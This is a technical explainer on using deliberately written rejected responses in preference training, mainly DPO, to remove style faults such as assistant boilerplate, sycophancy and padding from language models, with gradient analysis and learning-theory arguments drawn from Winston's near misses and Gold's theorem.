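# Anti-examples in preference training: using rejected responses to teach a language model a style

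## What is a rejected response, and when is it an anti-example?

Preference training uses a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and raises the probability that a language model gives the better answer relative to the worse. The worse answer is called the rejected response. In most datasets, it is an answer that a rater liked less. But a trainer can also deliberately write a competent, accurate answer whose only fault is its style, such as an opening that praises the question. This kind of rejected response is an anti-example. Trainers use anti-examples to remove unwanted stylistic habits from a model, and the main question is whether they work better than good examples.

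### Language models and supervised fine-tuning

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, after "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, while "of" gets very little. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Every possible answer to a prompt, good or bad, therefore has some probability, usually so small that practitioners work with its logarithm. Changing a model's style means moving probability away from answers in one style and towards answers in another.

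A model fresh from its first round of training, on a very large body of text, continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the case of an early GPT model with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Its output was another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The standard remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the trainer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, token by token. The model sees no bad answers at all. The quantity that SFT minimises, its loss, is

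$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{w,t}\mid x,\; y_{w,<t}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_w$ is the good answer, which is $T$ tokens long. The $w$ stands for "winner", from the notation for pairs. The symbol $y_{w,t}$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $y_{w,<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The model's adjustable numbers are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with those numbers. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples. Because of the minus sign, a higher probability gives a lower loss.

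The sum covers only the answer's tokens. *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), a handbook, explains that trainers typically leave out the prompt's tokens because the model has to write responses but will always be given the prompt. According to the handbook, an average loss of 2.3 per token corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. The formula has no term for an answer in the wrong style. Such an answer loses probability only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

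### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers. The answer marked as better is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Preference pairs are appealing partly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Jurafsky and Martin note that people can have an opinion about a result without knowing how to produce it.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used both kinds of data in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning and to rank model outputs from best to worse. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts and the ranking set had 33,000. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model to score an answer to a prompt, then used reinforcement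 learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but they were judging overall quality, not style. Ouyang and colleagues report that the model still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, an early example of one of the style faults discussed below.

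Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which turns two scores into a probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $r$ gives the score, $y_l$ is the rejected response ($l$ for "loser"), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it, and equal scores give a probability of one half. The reward model is trained to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible.

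Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They began with the usual reinforcement learning problem, which is to raise the score while paying a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model. This problem has a known solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for $r$ expresses the score through the two models: it equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for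 direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

An answer's gain, $g_\theta$, is its log-probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, minus its log-probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the chosen response's gain increases relative to the rejected response's. According to Jurafsky and Martin, $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

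Before the first training step, the two models are identical, so both gains are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 15. The gap has widened by 20, which $\beta$ scales down to 2, and the loss is about 0.13. The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had *fallen* by 5 and the rejected response's by 25, because only the gap enters the formula.

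Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes DPO as the most prominent method that needs no intermediate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Only the sentiment task is close to teaching a style. They recommend using the SFT model as the reference model or, if there isn't one, first fitting a reference model to the chosen responses. DPO therefore normally follows imitation rather than replacing it, which matters for any comparison of the two.

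### Three kinds of rejected response

The DPO loss doesn't account for why an answer lost. "Rejected" means only that another answer was preferred in a comparison, so quite different answers can get the label.

Many rejected responses were just less appealing to a rater. Jurafsky and Martin adapt an example from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preference pairs, in which a user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen response says that it can help but warns that it may make the user stink. The rejected response says that garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics and would probably help. Another rater could easily have preferred the rejected response. The two differ in caution, humour and what they claim, so you can't tell from this pair alone which difference decided the rater's choice.

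Other rejected responses are plainly bad. In a second example from the same dataset, the prompt is a question about what malaria is. The chosen response is a definition quoted from a public health agency, and the rejected response is a statement that the speaker does not know. A model can learn from this pair that it should answer the question, but very little about how to phrase the answer.

An anti-example is a rejected response whose only flaw is one particular fault of style. Someone writes it, or has a model write it, to be as accurate and useful as the chosen response. No rater has to label it, because the writer already knows which response is worse. If the fault is flattery, a rater who enjoys praise might have preferred it.

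Some methods nearly meet this definition. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) collect fewer than ten texts in the style a user wants and treat whatever the model writes for the same prompts as rejected. The method aims to teach style, and the rejected texts may be competent. But nobody designed them to show a fault, and they differ from the user's texts in content as well as style.

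A small case makes the definition concrete. A user writes that their sourdough comes out dense after two hours' proofing at 18 °C, and that they suspect the flour. The chosen response is short and plain:

> The flour is probably fine. Two hours at 18 °C is too short for sourdough, which rises slowly in a cool room, and underproofed dough bakes dense. Next time, you could wait until a dent from your finger springs back slowly. That may take a few more hours, or less time in a warmer spot.

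The rejected response gives the same advice after a different start:

> Great question! I'd be happy to help you with that. The flour is probably fine. Two hours at 18 °C is too short for sourdough, which rises slowly in a cool room, and underproofed dough bakes dense. Next time, wait until a dent from your finger springs back slowly. That may take a few hours more, or less if you find the dough a warmer spot.

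The replies differ by ten words that would fit almost any prompt, and those words are the rejected reply's only fault. If it had told the user to buy better flour and keep to two hours, it would be plainly bad, and the pair would teach the model about baking. If it had been as plain as the chosen reply but had recommended a night in the fridge, the choice between them would be a matter of taste.

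### Four faults of style

A style fault is a way of writing that the trainer wants to remove, as distinct from a factual error. Most of what follows concerns four style faults. *Assistant boilerplate* is stock chat-assistant phrasing that would fit almost any prompt, such as praise of the question or a closing offer of more help. *Therapy-style phrasing* is soothing or validating language about feelings in an answer that does not call for it. *Sycophancy* is praising the user without grounds or agreeing with them when they are factually wrong. *Padding* is text that lengthens an answer without adding information.

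These faults overlap. "Great question!" is boilerplate, and a strict reader could also count it as padding. Sycophancy causes a more serious difficulty because its two forms, praise and agreement, have different effects on accuracy. A response can praise the baker's keen eye and still be correct, but one that agrees the flour must be to blame is wrong, so the model learns correctness along with style from the pair. An experiment on sycophantic agreement is therefore weak evidence about style in general.

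Direct evidence about style is scarce. Lambert says that much of "character training", which shapes a model's personality and manner, involves controlling the language of the training data, for example by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". He adds that the subject was largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Most existing studies use small open models, and many measure correctness or sycophancy.

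### What the claim could mean

The claim that negative examples teach a style better than positive ones can mean three different things, and testing each requires its own experiment.

The mildest reading is that pairs work better than good examples alone. To test it, a researcher would train one copy of a model on the plain sourdough reply and others like it, and a second copy on the same replies together with their boilerplate versions. Shaikh and colleagues give a reason to expect better results from the pairs. Training on comparisons raises the probability of the good text and lowers that of the model's current output, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only raises the probability of the good text. Another reason they give for their own method's advantage over SFT is that generating comparisons gives it far more data. Unless an experiment controls for the amount of data, researchers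 can mistake the benefit of more text for the benefit of bad examples.

A much stronger reading is that training on bad examples alone works better than training on good ones alone. To test this, a researcher would train one copy of the model only on plain replies and another only on boilerplate replies marked as things to avoid. Standard DPO cannot run this test because its loss needs a chosen response in every pair, so the researcher would need a loss that only lowers the probability of the bad replies. A model trained that way might stop writing "Great question!" but open with "Certainly!" or nonsense instead, since the bad examples rule out neither. Plain replies show which responses should become more likely. Bad examples alone might still be enough, because a capable model can already explain underproofed dough and may only need to stop adding boilerplate.

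The last reading is that adding one more bad example to an existing set helps more than adding one more good one. This reading matters to a trainer who has 500 pairs and time to write either fifty more plain answers or fifty more faulty ones. The answer probably depends on what the set already contains, since the first few boilerplate openings may teach a good deal and the thousandth almost nothing. This reading is also independent of the stronger one, because bad examples could be useless by themselves and still be the best thing to add to a good collection. Showing that training on pairs beats imitation wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because that result shows only that the rejected responses added something, and fifty more good answers might have added as much.

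## How does a rejected response change what the model writes?

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. An SFT step makes the text it imitates more likely and all other text less likely, good or bad. A DPO step adds a push to make one particular text, the rejected response, less likely.

### The gradient of SFT

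At each position in an answer, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, because only the differences between them count. If the good answer has token $a$ at this position, the SFT loss there is

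$$-\log p_a = -z_a + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_a)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=a]$$

The last term is 1 for token $a$ and 0 for every other token. A training step moves against the gradient, so the logit of $a$ rises in proportion to $1-p_a$, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own token's probability. The changes add up to zero.

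How strongly SFT lowers a token's probability depends on how often the model already uses the token, not on how bad the token is. If "Great" starts 60% of a model's answers, SFT on a plain answer strongly lowers the probability of "Great". It would do the same to a good opening that was equally probable.

### The gradient of DPO

Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's gain minus the rejected response's gain, so that the DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the chain rule gives the direction of a training step:

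$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is an SFT step on the chosen response, and the second is an SFT step on the rejected response with the sign reversed. The reference model affects the update only through the weight in front of the brackets.

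That weight, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin $\Delta$ grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight is about 0.12 at a margin of 20 and less than 0.01 at a margin of 50. The pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore have the most effect on training, and those it already separates well have little. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

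The weight multiplies both terms equally, so it affects how far a pair moves the model but not the balance between making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight also doesn't always shrink enough when the model already tells the pair apart easily. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, found that the push on a rejected answer can stay large and noisy in such cases.

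### Why shared text cancels

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If two answers begin with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and the subtraction removes them. Suppose both replies in the sourdough pair gave the same advice word for word, but the rejected one ended with "Let me know if you have any other questions!" The terms for the advice would cancel, and the first difference would come right after it, where the chosen reply has the token that ends an answer and the rejected reply has "Let".

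The context is still the same for both replies at that point, so the model gives both the same list of probabilities, $p$. Write $e_w$ for a list with a 1 at the chosen reply's token and 0 everywhere else, and $e_l$ for the same thing with the rejected reply's token. Leaving out the weight, the two terms combine to

$$(e_w - p) - (e_l - p) = e_w - e_l$$

Preference training raises the logit of the end token, lowers the logit of "Let" by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. SFT on the chosen reply would have changed all of them.

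The cancellation is less exact when the contexts differ. In the original sourdough pair, the rejected reply opens with boilerplate, so its advice follows "Great question!", while the chosen reply starts with the advice. DPO raises the probability of the advice in the chosen reply and lowers it in the rejected one. These changes mostly cancel if the network treats the two contexts alike, which is plausible when they differ by only ten stock words. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis on how single training steps change a model's predictions, notes that the cancellation weakens as the two answers grow less similar. If the rejected reply gave the same advice in completely different words, DPO would lower the probability of its correct sentences along with its boilerplate.

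### A model with three openings

A toy model with only three ways to open an answer illustrates the difference. Opening A is plain and has a probability of 0.2, B is boilerplate and has 0.6, and C is also plain, just as good as A, and has 0.2. Each opening has its own logit.

The formula above gives a change of (+0.8, −0.6, −0.2) in the three logits for SFT on A. DPO on the pair A over B moves them in the direction (+1, −1, 0). The table scales the DPO step to the length of the SFT step, giving (+0.72, −0.72, 0), so that the rows differ only in direction. The last row shows SFT on A and C together, scaled to the same length.

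| Training step | Change in logits (A, B, C) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| SFT on A | +0.80, −0.60, −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| DPO on A over B | +0.72, −0.72, 0 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SFT on A and C | +0.42, −0.83, +0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

SFT on A and DPO raise A's probability by about the same amount, and DPO removes slightly more of the boilerplate. They differ most clearly on C. SFT lowers C's probability from 0.20 to 0.17 merely because C isn't A. DPO leaves C's logit unchanged, and C's probability rises to 0.22 because B loses more probability than A gains.

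That rise ends once A is more common than B. C, the good answer that the trainer left out, then loses probability under DPO too, though less than under SFT. If A, B and C stood at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the next SFT step on A would lower C to 0.13, and a DPO step of the same length would lower it to 0.17.

The other difference appears when boilerplate is already rare. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20. An SFT step on A moves the logits by (+0.25, −0.05, −0.20), so it lowers the logit of the good opening C four times as much as that of the boilerplate B. DPO's push on B depends only on the weight, not on how common B is. The weight shrinks slowly, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO step in the table reduces it from 0.50 to 0.46. This is the best argument from the gradients for using anti-examples to remove a habit that is already rare.

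The last row of the table shows that giving the model both good openings removes more boilerplate than the DPO pair does, without any bad example. In this toy setup, a rejected response is useful because the good examples are incomplete. A real prompt has far more acceptable openings than anyone could write down, so the good examples are always incomplete to some degree. Only experiments can show how much that matters for a given style.

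### What the toy leaves out

Each opening in the toy model has its own logit, so adjusting one logit changes the probabilities of the other openings only through the formula that converts logits to probabilities. In a real network, the same parameters produce every answer, so a training step that makes one text more likely also changes the probability of similar texts. Because an anti-example closely resembles the chosen response, making the chosen response more likely also changes the anti-example's probability.

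Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) measured this effect in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and the rejected responses sometimes ended up with the higher log-probability, even though the model had never trained on them. The researchers then added a penalty that favours the chosen response over the rejected one. With the same model and data, the log-probability of the rejected responses fell, while that of the chosen responses rose about as much as before.

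The measurement supports the claim that rejected answers became more likely on average, which is narrower than Hong and colleagues' description of SFT raising unwanted styles. HH-RLHF pairs differ in content and caution as well as style, and OPT-350M was still learning to write dialogue, which would make almost any dialogue more likely. Hong and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens of an answer, so the average could rise even if the style fault became rarer. For example, SFT on the plain sourdough reply would probably raise the probability of the advice inside the boilerplate reply and lower the probability of "Great" at its start. To find out whether a style fault is spreading, a trainer needs to measure the probability of the faulty words or count them in what the model writes.

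Later experiments suggest that the rise is partly temporary. Ren trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, another set of preference pairs, and tracked the likelihood of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. During SFT, rephrasings of the chosen answer first became more likely and then less likely. Ren's explanation is that training on the chosen answer also raises the likelihood of similar answers, but this effect weakens as the model becomes sure of the exact chosen answer, while the general downward pressure continues. Scrambled, ungrammatical answers became less likely throughout because they had too little in common with the chosen one to benefit. The experiments used general preference data and didn't test style, but a boilerplate copy of a plain reply is about as similar to it as a rephrasing, so a short run of SFT might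 make the copy more likely for a while.

Sharing parameters also affects DPO, but in the opposite direction. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients of the two answers in each UltraFeedback test pair, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after SFT. In 71.4% of the pairs, the gradients pointed in broadly the same direction. For those pairs, a step that changes the probability of one answer tends to move the other's the same way, so lowering the rejected answer's probability tends to lower the chosen answer's too.

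### DPO controls only the gap

An early attempt to explain DPO's weakness at raising good answers came from Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They let $x_1$ be the chosen response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x_2$ the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{x_1^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta}+x_2^{\beta}}, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_1}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

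If training has doubled the chosen response's probability and halved the rejected one's, then $x_1$ is 2, $x_2$ is 0.5, and the loss is four times as sensitive to a change in $x_2$ as to an equal change in $x_1$. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected text faster than it raises the probability of chosen text, so the model learns what to avoid more readily than what to write. Their analysis is theoretical, and they left experiments for later.

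One weakness of the derivation is that it treats the two ratios as quantities that training can adjust directly, when training adjusts the network's parameters. The two pushes in the DPO gradient are equal when measured in log-probabilities, so the four-to-one difference comes from the choice of units.

The conclusion can still hold for a simpler reason, which is that a response's log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. In the first DPO step of the toy example, the log-probability of A, the chosen answer, rises by 0.82, and that of B, the rejected answer, falls by 0.62. If the probabilities instead start at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A's log-probability rises by 0.17 and B's falls by 0.52. The rejected answer's log-probability falls faster than the chosen answer's rises only once the chosen answer has become the more likely of the two.

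A follow-up, *Rethinking DPO* (2025), makes the related point that if the rejected response's probability goes to zero, DPO can keep improving its loss whatever happens to the chosen response. In practice, the chosen response often becomes less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, another small open model, on pairs from HH-RLHF. The rejected responses' log-probability fell by 26.35 and the chosen responses' by 11.90. The gap widened by 14.45, so training was going well as measured by the loss, but a fall of 11.90 divides a response's probability by about 150,000. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern with preferences for correct code. Every kind of answer the researchers tracked became less likely, and the probability of the rejected answers and their near copies fell most.

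In these experiments, the probability of the chosen response fell, whereas Feng and colleagues expected it to rise slowly. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Part of the fall may come from doing SFT before preference training, as is usual. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that SFT on the chosen responses has already made them about as likely, on average, as the model can make them, so nearly any later change makes them less likely. In its experiments, the probability of the chosen responses fell when SFT came first and showed little trend when it didn't. This can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues also saw the fall in models that had skipped SFT.

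### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses become less likely, something else must become more likely. When a token in the rejected response follows a context that doesn't occur in the chosen response, only the downward push acts on it. This push is an SFT gradient step in reverse. It lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most.

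If the rejected token is common, this is harmless. When A, B and C have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a reversed step on B alone changes them to 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27, so both plain openings become more likely. But if B is rare and the three start at 0.79, 0.01 and 0.20, the same kind of step changes them to about 0.88, 0.002 and 0.12. B had almost no probability to lose, so the main effect is to shift probability from C to A.

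Ren calls this the squeezing effect. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced it in a small classifier with three classes. They first trained it to prefer one class, then trained it against a second. The second class became less likely, but so did the third, which they hadn't targeted, and only the first became more likely.

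Ren saw the same thing in language models during DPO. The chosen answers, the rejected answers and even unrelated text all became less likely, while the token that was already most likely at each position became even more likely. After long runs, the models sometimes repeated the same text over and over. One output that Ren reproduces is a repeated thank-you to the user for "using me", which is assistant boilerplate produced by preference training.

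A trainer with a list of style faults therefore needs to know how often the model commits each one. If boilerplate opens 60% of the model's answers, training can lower its probability a long way. The risk comes later, when the model hardly ever writes the boilerplate but the pairs keep pushing its probability down. A fault that was rare to begin with carries this risk from the first step. The risk is greater when training uses only rejected responses, because no chosen response then guides which text becomes more likely instead.

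## Why might a style be easier to teach by showing what it is not?

A single good answer doesn't show which of its features matter. The plain sourdough reply has no greeting, but it is also under sixty words long, starts with "The flour" and mentions a finger. A model that imitates it could pick up any of these features. Comparing the reply with a version that opens with "Great question!" makes the greeting stand out. This argument for bad examples comes from research on toy blocks, long before chat models.

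### Near misses and the arch

Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of children's building blocks. According to Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), the program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, and could recognise some relations, such as contact and support, from the start.

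The first scene was an arch, with one brick resting on two upright ones, and the program stored its description. In the second scene the uprights touched, and the teacher labeled it as not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions, identified the contact as the difference, and added a rule that the uprights must not touch. In the third scene, also not an arch, the uprights did not support the top, so the program added a rule that they must. The fourth scene was an arch with a wedge on top. The smallest class the program knew that contained both bricks and wedges was "prism", so it widened its description to allow any prism on top.

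The second and third scenes are near misses, which are negative examples that differ from a good one in few respects, ideally one. A scene with both faults would have been harder to use, because the program could not have identified which fault disqualified it. The boilerplate sourdough reply is also a near miss, since it differs from the plain reply in little more than its opening.

Winston's program also needed good examples. A near miss needs an arch to be near, and only a good example could teach the program that a wedge is allowed. The arch example therefore supports training on pairs over training on good examples alone, but not training on bad examples alone. The program also needed a careful teacher. Minsky and Papert warn that scenes in the wrong order could send it irreparably off track, and that the result depended on the concepts it already had and on which differences it treated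 as important. A language model has no explicit list of important differences. The sourdough pair narrows the fault to ten words, but a model might still learn from it to avoid praise, exclamation marks or any opening that addresses the user.

Near misses are not always necessary, either. Connell and Brady (1985), in *Generating and Generalizing Models of Visual Objects*, substantially modified one of Winston's later programs, and their version could learn concepts of two-dimensional shapes from positive examples only.

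### An absence is invisible in one text

A plain style is defined largely by what it leaves out, such as praise for the question, closing offers of help, and soothing words in reply to a factual question. A good example of the style lacks all of these, but it also lacks many other things, including footnotes, rhymes and semicolons. Nothing in the text shows which absences are deliberate.

Winston's program had the same difficulty. The uprights in the first scene did not touch, but the description merely left out any contact relation between them. The program added the gap to its concept only when it was given a scene in which the uprights touched.

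This argument is strong for a single text and weaker for a collection. Suppose a model opens 60% of its answers with boilerplate. If good writing allowed boilerplate at that rate, ten examples in a row would lack it only about once in ten thousand times, so ten good examples are strong evidence that the absence is deliberate. If a fault appears in only 2% of answers, ten examples would all lack it by chance 82% of the time, and it would take about 150 examples to bring that below 5%. A single anti-example can show the rare fault directly. The case for anti-examples is therefore strongest for rare faults, where imitation also does the least to make the faulty words less likely.

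Anti-examples are limited too, because they show only the faults that the trainer thought of. A collection of good texts also avoids faults that nobody has listed.

### Removing a habit

A chat model already has a strong default style before anyone tries to change it. If the model can also write plainly, the trainer only has to remove a habit and doesn't have to demonstrate a new skill.

Some evidence suggests that such models can already write in other styles. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Index SLM Technical Report* that changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, reliably changes the register of their 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. In work on a different topic, *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that training on a few hundred wrong answers improved a model's choices on science questions far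 more than training on thousands of right ones. They concluded that the model must already have had the knowledge. Their experiment measured correctness on multiple-choice tests and did not require the model to write any text.

The argument has two weaknesses. SFT on good examples suppresses a model's most frequent habits the most, so it also works against a strong default manner. And suppressing one stock greeting may only lead the model to use another. The argument also doesn't apply to a model fresh from pretraining, which has no assistant manner to remove.

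### Gold's theorem

Learning theory offers a more formal reason to use negative examples. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could work out from examples if it had unlimited time. In his model, a language is a set of strings. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives strings from the target one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string in the target eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language is the target. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

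Take a list of languages made up of written laughter:

$$L_n = \{\text{ha},\ \text{haha},\ \dots,\ \text{ha}^n\} \quad (n = 1, 2, 3, \dots), \qquad L_\infty = \{\text{ha},\ \text{haha},\ \text{hahaha},\ \dots\}$$

Here $\text{ha}^n$ is "ha" repeated $n$ times, so $L_3$ contains laughs of up to three syllables and $L_\infty$ contains laughs of every length. Suppose some learner could succeed on every language in the list. An adversary shows it "ha" over and over. The target could be $L_1$, so the learner must eventually guess $L_1$. The adversary then shows "haha" until the learner guesses $L_2$, then "hahaha" until it guesses $L_3$, and so on forever. Every laugh eventually appears, so the target is $L_\infty$, but the learner never stops changing its guess. So no learner can succeed on the whole list.

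Negative examples remove the obstacle. In Gold's other setting, the learner eventually sees every possible string, labeled as inside or outside the language. At each step, it can guess the first candidate language on its list that fits all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate ahead of the target disagrees with the target about some string, so the learner rules it out once it sees that string's label.

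Positive examples can't rule out a candidate that includes the whole target and more, because every example of the target also fits that candidate. Similarly, plain answers alone can't rule out the larger set of answers with or without boilerplate, because every plain answer also belongs to that set.

### Text that is both valid and varied

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that writing in a language, as a chat model must, is easier than identifying it. For any list of candidate languages, a learner that sees only positive examples can reach a point after which every string it produces is new and valid. Their method sacrifices variety to ensure validity, and they left open whether a learner could have both.

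Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, took up that question. Let $K$ be the target language, $S$ the examples so far, and $\text{supp}(G)$ the set of strings that a generator $G$ can produce. The two requirements are

$$\text{consistency: } \text{supp}(G) \subseteq K \setminus S, \qquad \text{breadth: } \text{supp}(G) \supseteq K \setminus S$$

A generator is consistent if it produces only valid strings it hasn't seen, and it has breadth if it can produce all of them. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a generator that could only write "I am a language model" would never produce an invalid string.

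Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, with positive examples alone, no generator that writes token by token can meet both requirements on a list that defeats Gold's learner. If one did, the strings it could produce would be exactly the unseen part of the target. A computer can check whether a token-by-token generator could produce a given string, so a learner could use this check to identify the target. This contradicts the assumption that the list defeats every learner. With labelled negative examples, both requirements can be met for every list, because the learner can identify the language as Gold described and then generate from it.

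The theorem is about valid strings in general, and Kalavasis and colleagues apply it to hallucination, in which a model makes up plausible falsehoods. For style, consistency would mean never writing boilerplate, and breadth would mean keeping the full range of plain answers. A model trained only on good examples might then use only a few safe openings, or keep its range and produce some boilerplate. The toy model with three openings had a small version of this problem, since imitating one plain opening made the other plain one rarer.

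### From infinite data to finite training

These theorems differ from practice most in their negative examples. They assume a labelled list that eventually covers every invalid string, including gibberish, whereas a trainer has perhaps a few thousand anti-examples that illustrate a handful of faults. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, with both positive and negative examples, the chance of failing to identify the language falls exponentially as examples accumulate. But the constants in that result depend on the unknown source of the data, so a trainer can't use it to calculate how many examples are needed.

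The impossibility results are just as far removed from preference training. Kalavasis and colleagues recall that positive examples are enough to identify a language from any finite list of candidates, or from any list containing only finite languages. If the only candidates were "plain answers" and "plain or boilerplate answers", a learner could guess the first until it saw a boilerplate answer. A chat model also has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum answer length, so it has finitely many possible answers. Strictly speaking, Gold's obstacle therefore doesn't arise, although no one could show the model every good answer.

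A real learner also brings expectations to the data. The calculation with ten plain examples worked only because the rate of boilerplate was known in advance. Linguists have argued over a similar point about children. Johnson (2004) describes the argument that if children get no negative evidence, they must have an innate ability that steers them away from languages that are too broad, but reports that views differ about what Gold's theorem shows. Pretraining could partly steer a language model in the same way, because it gives the model strong expectations about which kinds of text go together.

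Occasional style mistakes, such as one "Certainly!" in fifty answers, would also hardly matter, but the theory's consistency requirement allows no errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends the theory to generators that may make errors at a fixed rate. For every combination of error rate and breadth, there is a collection of languages for which a generator can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. It is still unknown whether a generator can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

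In his lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, Shafer (2021) explains that Gold's definition was popular until Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning in the 1980s, and that the limitations of Gold's definition help to motivate the newer one. PAC theory deals with how many examples a learner needs to be roughly right with high probability, which is much closer to what a trainer wants to know. Gold's theorem and its successors show that good examples can be insufficient in principle, however many there are, but they give no estimate of how much fifty anti-examples would add to five hundred good answers.

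### "Discriminative rather than enumerable"

Li and colleagues, who built their small open models at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, make a practical version of the argument. They write that preference learning helps most with tasks whose criteria are "discriminative rather than enumerable", meaning that people can tell a better answer from a worse one but could never list all the right answers. Their main example is writing, where imitation holds the model to one target text even though many others would have been as good. Style fits their description of such tasks well.

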